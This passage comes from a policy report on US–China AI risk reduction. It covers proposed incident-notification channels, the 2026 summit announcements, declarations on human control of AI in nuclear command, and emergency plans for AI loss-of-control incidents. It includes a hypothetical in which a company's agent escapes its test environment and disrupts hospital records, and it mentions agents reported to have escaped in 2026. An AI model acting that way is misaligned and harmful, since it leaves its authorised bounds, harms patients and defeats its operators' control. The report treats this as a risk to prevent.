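An existing communication line might be enough for a malfunctioning drone, since an officer can report the malfunction without knowing its cause. A call about a runaway AI system would require technical experts at both ends, and the line would be useless if the call took two days to arrange.

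Ruhl models the proposal on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version could include advance notice of large training runs and of new military systems that use AI. This is the least practical part of the proposal, because such notices would reveal to a rival what a company or military is building. The US government might also not know about large training runs. Ruhl points to a 2023 executive order that required companies to report them to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

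The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a narrower channel in mind. Karson and Koh set out its provisional thinking after the leaders' summit of May 2026, in seven principles:

1. Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in AI and two parties can coordinate more easily than many.
2. The channel carries only technical information about incidents, and staff use it routinely so that it works in an emergency.
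3. Taking part is voluntary. Nobody accepts enforceable commitments or gains an advantage.
4. The channel deals with risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists.
5. Both governments formally recognise the channel, provide for its renewal and keep investing in it.
6. Civilian agencies run it, because political disputes may disrupt military contacts more easily.
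7. The two governments can later widen its scope or admit other countries.

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This high threshold would probably have excluded the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, and it suits an emergency line better than routine use, which needs to cover less serious events. A three-tier framework would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. Karson and Koh do not define the tiers in their preview, but presumably at least one would be for ordinary exchanges.

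They would also use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that have been traced to a state. If officials read "clearly" strictly, the incident channel stays open for the uncertain cases in which a government most needs an explanation.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office. The State Department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has agreements to test the leading American companies' models before release. The two could run an "AI Risk Reduction Center", with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The Chinese equivalents would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. The foreign ministry lacks technical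 expertise, so the CAC might take the lead instead.

Karson and Koh expect that the CAC could pass a notice to specialists without first sending it up the political chain. China's handling of past crisis calls gives reason to doubt this. The CAC is a Communist Party organ as well as a state body, and its closeness to the leadership could speed up a reply or make its officials wait for instructions.

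Someone also has to agree beforehand on what the messages mean, and discuss afterwards what went wrong. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, would give these jobs to a standing dialogue with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
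- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's drone.

The model for the dialogue is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side benefits from attending. But China cancelled these meetings, along with other military talks, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. A regular meeting can keep definitions up to date, but it can't be relied on during a dispute.

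### How the two governments reached an agreement

At a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ruhl warned soon afterwards that diplomats would have to produce measures quickly if they wanted the talks to lead to more than discussion. The diplomats did not set up an incident channel, but the two presidents agreed on a statement about AI and nuclear weapons before Biden left office.

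Concern rose again in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. Karson and Koh think Mythos changed the Trump administration's approach to the most capable models and led to an executive order strengthening government oversight of them. Mythos also worried Chinese specialists. China's 2025 national emergency plan had already put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control".

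Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up an AI dialogue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably begin within four to eight weeks. Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* was less positive, noting that the leaders had discussed AI only lightly and that neither government's account mentioned their competition over technology.

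The next step came about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, later than Bessent had suggested. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China's commerce ministry counts this round of talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

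Xi then travelled to Washington. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House announced the channel late the next evening. Trump could accept it without contradicting himself, because a channel does not limit what American companies may build.

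### What the two governments announced

Each government published its own version of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints the two side by side.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
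| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are trivial, but the one between "SI" and "AI" could matter. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text does not use the term. A Chinese official who took "super intelligence" in its older sense, of a system far more capable than people, might conclude that an ordinary agent loose in a power company's network was outside the channel's scope. A short list of events to report would remove the ambiguity without requiring either government to give up its preferred term.

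The same summit produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on details. Keeping the AI channel separate from the military one fits the IAPS designs better than Ruhl's, which would have put civilian and military incidents on one line. The separation leaves unclear which line an officer should use if a military AI system damages a civilian network.

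Bessent later added, in November, that each government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The table compares the public statements with the IAPS designs on the six conditions a measure must meet to be ready.

| Condition | IAPS designs | Public statements by mid-November 2026 |
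|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Shared definitions and a standard message form | One sentence from each government |
| Point of contact | State Department with CAISI; foreign ministry with the CAC | No office named |
| Authority to share | Voluntary exchange, with better reporting inside each country | Nothing announced |
| Equipment | Could draw on the State Department's experience with nuclear risk | A "direct" channel of unstated type |
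| Trigger | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | A "serious" incident, not defined |
| Rehearsal | Regular exchanges outside emergencies | No drill announced |

Neither government had said publicly what the recipient of an alert must do. By this measure, the channel was still an intention in mid-November, although officials may have agreed on more in private.

It is also unclear which ministries will run the channel. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks for the United States, and China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue, but insisted on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with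 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Ten days later a reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a news item from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

The economic officials have some advantages as hosts because they meet often and have reached agreements with each other before. But few people in a finance or commerce ministry can judge whether an escaped agent is still running, and the same officials could have to handle a tariff dispute on the day an alert arrives. They could keep the political dialogue and leave the messages to CAISI and the CAC.

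### The Shenzhen meeting and after

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the AI dialogue when they met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, with trade and energy also on the agenda. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On 20 November, Bessent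 described a shared position on human involvement in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His reported remarks don't mention who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger its use or when it would open.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for one, and they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. By late November, there were no public reports that either government had used the channel, though a message could have gone unreported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least name the two offices.

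### The dispute over what the channel can achieve

According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder progress. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management seemed intended to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Contacts between officials, unlike Trump's friendship with Xi, can survive a change of president.

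Even a channel that starts small can help contain an escaped AI agent. A list of the internet addresses the agent is using lets the recipient block them and reveals almost nothing about how the model works. Other warnings are too dangerous to give a rival in enough detail to stop an incident. Advance notice to Beijing of the cryptographic weaknesses found in late 2026, for example, would have helped Chinese hackers as well as Chinese defenders. A greater limitation is that engineers cannot promise restraint. If patients have died, the leaders will decide whether to retaliate, so the technical staff need a quick way to reach them.

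Others think the two governments must first agree on more. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they have not agreed how to decide which incidents deserve a warning or how to react to one, so one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A more ambitious agreement would add red lines, which are things neither country will allow an AI system to do. These would give officials a firmer basis for saying that something has gone wrong and demanding that the other side stop it.

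Red lines would take much longer to negotiate than the reporting criteria LaRoche wants. Trump and Xi have not defined even their minimum guardrails, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Negotiators would also have to work out how each country could check what the other's laboratories were doing. The two governments can agree to report an escaped agent without agreeing on what kinds of agent anyone may build, so they should write the reporting criteria without waiting for red lines.

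Sceptics doubt that China will join the channel on reasonable terms, and Karson and Koh acknowledge the concern that Beijing will demand concessions, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither government has a reason to use the channel as leverage if both believe they benefit from it, and that the two countries' views of the danger are converging. Xi's repeated calls for AI safeguards support their argument.

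But the two countries might benefit unequally. Most of the AI agents publicly known to have escaped in 2026 came from American companies. If that pattern continues, the United States will send most of the warnings and China will receive them. China would then have good reason to keep the channel open, but members of Congress might ask what the United States was getting in return. The pattern could also reflect how little Chinese companies disclose, in which case the United States has even more reason to want a way to ask China about incidents.

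The channel's links to the trade talks are a more immediate danger. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say new American limits on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could also strain relations. Washington announced those chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and talked about AI, which is some evidence that the channel can withstand trade disputes. But one case doesn't show that it would survive a collapse of the truce.

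China may still not answer, as it has not in several past crises. This matters most when Washington needs information about a Chinese agent, because asking achieves nothing until someone answers. If Washington is instead warning about an American agent, the warning helps Chinese network operators even if nobody in Beijing replies.

### A hospital network under attack

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that finds and repairs faults in medical software. The agent gets out of the test environment, enters the network of a hospital group in Hangzhou and tries to repair the servers that hold patient records, restarting them one after another. Doctors lose access to the records, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. Chinese security staff trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States, but can't tell whether a company, a criminal or an intelligence agency is using them.

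The company notices after six hours. If California's reporting law applies, the company has another 24 hours to tell an authority, because lives are at risk. No rule obliges that authority to tell China. If Washington decided to call on the military line, which requires 48 hours' notice, the two governments would first speak 78 hours after the intrusion began. By then Chinese leaders would probably have decided whom to blame.

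A dedicated channel could reduce this to a few hours after the company notices. The company would have to call Washington at once, and the American duty officer would need standing permission to send a first message before all the facts were in. To be useful, that message would have to contain:

1. the name of the sending office, the time, and a contact who will answer at any hour;
2. the network affected and the time when the intrusion began, so that Chinese officials can match the message to what their own staff are seeing;
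3. what the sender believes happened, which here is that a company's agent escaped from a test and no government agency ordered the intrusion;
4. whether the agent is still running, whether the company can stop it, and who has confirmed this;
5. the internet addresses and accounts that the agent is using, so that the hospitals can block it;
6. what the agent has changed, and any response that could make the damage worse, such as switching off a server during a repair;
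7. what the sender does not yet know;
8. a request for acknowledgement, and the time of the next update.

All this fits on one page. If the two governments agree beforehand on the order of the items, a Chinese duty officer can pass on the addresses before anyone has translated the rest. Details of the model's design and how it escaped can follow later, since they don't help a hospital restore its records that night.

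Beijing could not verify the claim that nobody ordered the intrusion, but it could check some of the other information. If the message includes a plan for the company to disconnect three servers at 14:00, technicians in Hangzhou can see whether the traffic stops then. If it does, that would show that the sender knew where the agent was and was willing to help, which may be enough to delay retaliation while the two sides talk. It would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence agency could also stop its own attack on schedule.

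Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. This rule makes sense for accusations, which tend to start arguments, but each government should be free, and expected, to identify agents from its own companies. A strict reading of the rule would exclude that identification, which is the most valuable part of the message.

The case is harder if the agent is Chinese and the hospitals are in Ohio. The Chinese company may not have noticed, or may not have told its government, so Washington would have to ask first. Its message could give the addresses, the times and the effects on the hospitals, ask China to find and stop the agent, and state when the hospitals need an answer. Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report on its own models. He didn't mention a victim's right to ask or any duty to reply. The two governments could start by agreeing to acknowledge every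 message within an hour. Washington would then know that someone had read its request, and Beijing would be committed to nothing more. The hospitals would have to block the agent themselves in the meantime.

Washington might also send its question to the wrong government. Bessent has complained that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, but anyone can download many of those models and run them anywhere. If a criminal in a third country used one against the hospitals in Ohio, Chinese officials might know nothing about the attack and be unable to stop it. The trigger should therefore depend on who is operating an agent and where it is running, rather than on the nationality of the company that trained the model.

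## Declarations on AI in military command

States make declarations on AI in military command partly to influence what other states think of them before a crisis. If an escaped AI agent entered a network that carries missile warnings, commanders would have minutes to respond. That is too little time for a message to reach the other capital and for officials there to translate it, believe it and answer, so both sides would have to act on what they already thought of each other.

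### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a response and release its weapons. Arrangements differ between countries and many details are secret, but the process has roughly five steps.

1. **Warning.** Satellites and radars pick up signs of missile launches. AI could sort this data and raise the alarm.
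2. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the signs are real and what the attacker is aiming at. AI could combine data from many sensors and estimate how likely an attack is.
3. **Decision.** The national leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. AI could draft the options or recommend one.
4. **Order.** Staff send an authenticated order to the forces. AI could route it around damaged communication links.
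5. **Release.** Crews check the order and launch. An automated system could in principle do this without them.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. Under a policy known as launch on warning, a country fires its own missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them, so it has to complete all five steps in that time. This is why armed forces are interested in faster warning and assessment.

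AI is already used in parts of these systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists. The participants identified eight areas of the nuclear enterprise where AI can be used. They generally worried less about areas far from any launch, such as weapons research and maintenance, than about AI advising a president.

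In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*), Lin (2025) finds no serious proposal to let a computer take the third step, the decision to launch. States therefore give up little by promising to keep that decision human, and the value of the promise depends on how much of the other four steps it covers. The table shows how three texts, read by their plain meaning, apply to the five steps.

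| Step | Biden and Xi, 2024: human control over the decision | US, Britain and France, 2022: human control of actions critical to informing and executing it | UN General Assembly, 2025: human control and oversight of command systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |
| Assessment | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |
| Decision | Covered | Covered by implication | Covered |
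| Order | Not clearly covered | Covered | Covered |
| Release | Not clearly covered | Covered | Probably covered |

Lin describes a system that would satisfy a narrow promise. Software processes and assesses the satellite and radar data, then gives the leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader still decides, but knows only what the software has supplied. People also tend to defer to computers, as in the *Vincennes* case.

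In November 1979, an operational American warning computer falsely displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into it. Lin argues that an AI system combining the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the attack as real, because a good training tape imitates exactly what the sensors would show. Recognizing the false alarm required information beyond that data. A better-designed system might have compared the computer's display with signals taken directly from the radar stations, so the case is evidence against relying on a single stream of data, whether a person or a machine reads it.

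The word "decision" is also ambiguous. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could reportedly pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. A person still had to send the order, but the system helped determine when that person had the authority to send it. A government could describe such an arrangement as human control.

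Some dangerous uses of AI lie outside nuclear command, and Lin gives two examples. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. An AI system might also have authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. The country that lost them might see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, particularly if the satellites also served its nuclear forces. None of the three texts in the table covers either case.

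### The declarations so far

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge by nuclear-armed states in July 2022, in a paper submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human "control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain had made a looser promise of "human political control" in a defence strategy six weeks earlier, and the United States repeated the broader commitment in its own nuclear policy review that October.

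Later texts covered more countries, but most contained weaker commitments. The main ones, listed below, include three from the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | Date | Supporters | Main content | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge | July 2022 | US, Britain, France | Human control of critical actions before and after a nuclear decision | China, Russia |
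| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Responsible military use of AI | Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration | November 2023 | More than 50 states | Responsible development and use of military AI | China, Russia |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states, including the US | More detailed principles | China, Russia |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | US, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Open to no one else |
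| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 states | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | 9 against, 44 abstentions |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2025 | 167 states | Three days of informal exchanges | 5 against, 5 abstentions |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing | US, China |

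The Political Declaration lost its most specific commitment during drafting. The version that Washington published in February 2023 contained the 2022 language on nuclear weapons, but the final version in November did not. The remaining commitments depend on words such as "responsible", "appropriate" and "auditable", which Lin notes each state defines for itself. This vagueness could allow more governments to sign, but it would also make violations hard to prove.

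Support from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, has also declined at the REAIM summits. Both accepted the 2023 text, only the United States accepted the 2024 text, and neither accepted the 2026 text. By then the Trump administration had also voted against both UN resolutions, so it seems unlikely to try hard to win new supporters for the Political Declaration.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for "human control and oversight" to continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate all nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding, but every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). These included the United States, Britain, France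 and China, which had all already promised some form of human control.

These states may still have been sincere in their earlier promises. The resolution ties human control to the abolition of nuclear weapons and covers whole systems, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covered one decision. A government could also object to other countries telling it how to run its nuclear forces. Still, the vote shows that these states would rather choose the wording of such commitments themselves. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

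The American objection went beyond nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation warned that the other resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against that resolution. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, while China neither abstained nor voted against it.

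The UN General Assembly has dealt separately with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2024, its disarmament committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, for talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). Those talks concern weapons in the field more than command systems.

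### From the Biden–Xi statement to Shenzhen

In Beijing's account of the November 2024 meeting, which Lin quotes, both presidents stressed "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published a nearly identical sentence. Because both governments agreed on the point and published it, neither could easily disown it later.

Trump and Xi have not publicly repeated that sentence. Their September 2026 summit produced eight agreed outcomes, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). These include the AI incident channel but no commitment on AI and nuclear weapons.

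After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. Using nuclear weapons is surely a major military action, so the new understanding, as Bessent described it, would include the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons and go well beyond it.

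There are two reasons for caution. First, involvement is a weaker standard than control, since an officer who approves whatever appears on a screen is involved. Second, the Chinese side has not published the same statement. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but the sentence was about the technology's safety risks and did not mention armed forces. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

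Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration's four points do not mention AI. One more sentence could have committed all three leaders to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. That commitment would have been most useful from Russia, which is not on Lin's list of nuclear-armed states that have made such a pledge. The leaders could still make it in the promised dialogue.

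A government can later confirm an agreement that only the other side had announced. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not confirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Four months later, China's own list of outcomes included an agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The two leaders' December meeting in Miami would be a convenient occasion to do the same for military AI. Until then, the 2024 sentence remains the better text to build on, because both governments published it.

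### How a declaration could change behaviour

An American declaration that only a president can order a launch can help in a crisis. If an American missile force suddenly went on alert, Chinese officers who believed the declaration would have less reason to fear that software had already ordered a launch, though they would still have to worry about what the president intended. Nobody outside the Chinese military can tell whether its officers believe the declaration.

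A declaration can also help people inside the government that made it. An officer who thinks a proposed warning system gives people too little time to check its output can argue that the system violates a presidential commitment, which carries more weight than a personal opinion. These arguments would take place in classified meetings, so the public would rarely learn whether they succeeded.

Laws provide better evidence than declarations. The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act specifically mentions checking messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It therefore covers the order and release steps, which the Biden–Xi sentence does not clearly cover.

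The act came about five weeks after that sentence, but Congress had been working on the bill for months, so the meeting with Xi probably did not cause it. The 2022 pledges are a more plausible influence, although lawmakers may simply have shared the same concern. The provision is only a statement of policy, with no inspections, penalties or spending limits. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several House members had introduced a tougher bill that would have barred federal money for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

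Britain's national strategy came before the joint declaration, which suggests that governments often use international declarations to announce policies they have already decided on. A declaration may still make a policy harder to reverse, because a later government would have to explain the change to other countries as well as its own officials. China publishes too little about its nuclear command to show whether the 2024 sentence changed anything there.

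### Promises that nobody can check

Arms control treaties usually limit things that others can see. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, and observers can track a missile test. Lin argues that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". The work takes place indoors, often with civilian technology, and even an inspector standing beside a computer cannot tell what it does without examining the running code. A cheating government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that states should not rely on mutual agreements to protect themselves from a rival's AI.

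The argument is most convincing for uses that give one side an advantage. If both countries promised not to use AI to hunt submarines, each would have a strong reason to cheat and no way to catch the other. But a government has reason to keep a promise of human control over nuclear launches even if nobody checks, because it would be among the victims if it let a malfunctioning machine start a nuclear war. Lin therefore expects more from states restraining their own use of AI than from agreements between them.

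A declaration on AI in military command is easiest to believe when it commits a state to something it would have done anyway, which limits the declaration's value. A promise to limit AI in warning and assessment would restrict states more but be less credible, because a state may hope to gain valuable minutes by using AI there, and its rivals cannot see how much it trusts the results.

Critics of these declarations can also argue that human decisions are the greater nuclear danger. Lin considers nuclear war much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin without one. During a conventional war, a frightened or badly informed leader may choose to use nuclear weapons even if every computer is working properly. An American president can give the order without anyone else's agreement. A promise that humans will decide does not reduce this danger, and it may make the existing arrangements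 seem safer than they are.

History supports both sides. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He kept a machine's error from going further, but people had also put both countries' forces in a position where an error could matter so much. A handful of false alarms can't show whether people or machines are the greater danger, and replacing people with machines would not resolve the quarrels between their governments.

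Giving leaders more time would help with both concerns. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that delay can calm a nuclear crisis because it lets diplomats talk. A leader with three minutes to consider a computer's recommendation has only formal control. AI could give leaders more time if it resolved conflicting signals sooner and they used the minutes saved to think. It could also leave them less time if commanders came to expect an answer as fast as the software's. A declaration that covers only the decision does not affect which of these happens.

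Changing a country's nuclear forces might reduce the risk more than a declaration would. Lin points out that a country without land-based missiles that an enemy could destroy in a first strike would have less need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether or not AI produced it. But giving up such missiles is expensive, politically difficult and impossible to arrange in the week after an incident.

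### Wording that would commit a state to more

Even without inspectors, governments could make declarations more useful by promising things that someone can observe, or by being specific enough for their own officials to recognise a violation.

| Promise | Who could notice a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons human | Senior officials in that state | Most states say they already do this |
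| Publish the doctrine that applies the promise | Anyone, once the deadline passes | The doctrine may be vague |
| Exchange standards for testing AI in command systems | The other state's specialists | A good standard does not show that anyone follows it |
| Name uses of AI that are excluded | Officers, engineers, auditors and legislators | Outsiders cannot see inside the system |
| Check every warning against separate sensor data | Officers on duty | It may cost time |

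Publishing doctrine is the only one of these that every other country could check. If a government promised to publish within six months and did not, its failure would be public. Even a short document would help if it stated which jobs are reserved for people. Foreign analysts could compare it with later budgets, contracts and official testimony, although this comparison would work much better for the United States than for China or Russia.

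Testing standards would give the other side some evidence of competence. The Federation's options include tests of how systems behave under attack and how well people and AI work together. A standard that measured how often officers caught a planted error would provide better evidence of human control than a promise to keep an officer in the room. Each side would have to withhold results that revealed a weakness in a working system.

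A list of excluded uses would help domestic officials most. It should start with the clearest cases: AI may not decide whether to launch, create or authenticate a launch order, or release a weapon. Lin offers six conditions for judging less obvious uses. An application is safer if errors would do little harm, companies already run something similar, people have time to review the output, and someone can tell whether it was right. It is also safer if the rest of the system works without it and people can limit the damage from a failure.

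Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions, but judging in real time whether an attack has begun fails most of them. The stakes are as high as possible, there is almost no time for review, and the right answer may not be clear until a warhead explodes. A list would also help prevent a tool approved for maintenance from gradually being used for targeting, a risk the Federation calls "function creep". The Federation's participants thought that AI companies should set similar limits, such as refusing to let their systems hold launch authority. Such limits would be one more obstacle for a government, though it could turn to another supplier or build its own system.

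The promise about separate sensor data would address the 1979 problem most directly. The United States already tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, usually satellites and ground radar, so the promise might add little burden. The second source has to bypass the AI system that produced the warning, because if the same software processes both, a single error could make both appear to show an attack.

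Governments could draft a short text now and keep it for a crisis:

1. People decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and people authenticate and carry out the order.
2. No AI-generated warning of attack goes to a national leader as confirmed until an officer has checked it against data that the AI system has not processed.
3. Within six months, each state publishes the rule by which its armed forces apply the first two points.

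The first point extends the sentence China and the United States accepted in 2024 and is close to what American law already requires. The third lets each government write its own rule, which may ease the objection that nuclear-armed states seem to have had to the UN resolution. The second will be the hardest to agree on, because it covers warning systems that each side keeps secret and might not want to slow down. If negotiators had only a weekend, they could issue the first and third points and refer the second to the nuclear-risk dialogue the three leaders promised in Shenzhen.

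## Emergency plans, joint exercises and exchange of test methods

A warning about an AI incident helps only if the office that receives it knows what to do next. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese company's AI agent was inside a hospital network in Ohio, the American duty officer would have some internet addresses and a contact in Beijing, but might not know which agency should take charge or whether anyone could order a cloud company to disconnect the agent's servers. Governments can settle such questions beforehand in a response plan and test it in exercises.

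### What a response plan contains

The first step in an emergency plan is to put one office in charge. Health officials, police and cybersecurity specialists all have some responsibility for an incident in a hospital network, and each may assume that another is handling it.

An emergency plan also needs a severity scale with an action attached to each level. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without clear thresholds, a junior official has to decide alone whether an incident is serious enough to wake a minister.

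The hardest question is who may order a model or service suspended. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, as Google did in February 2024 when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite that case and add that cloud companies could cut off the hardware a runaway system needs. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so officials would depend on the cloud companies and on the victims' own defences. Suspension can also do harm. If hospitals elsewhere use the same model to read scans, the plan should specify another way to read them.

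The plan lists the companies to call, including the developer, the cloud providers and the operators of the affected networks. Zhang and colleagues also suggest vetting outside experts in advance.

Finally, someone has to inform the public. The first statement can cover which services are down, what people should do and when to expect more news. It shouldn't name a culprit before investigators are sure, because a government will find it hard to back down after publicly accusing another.

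### American practices for developers

The most detailed American text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

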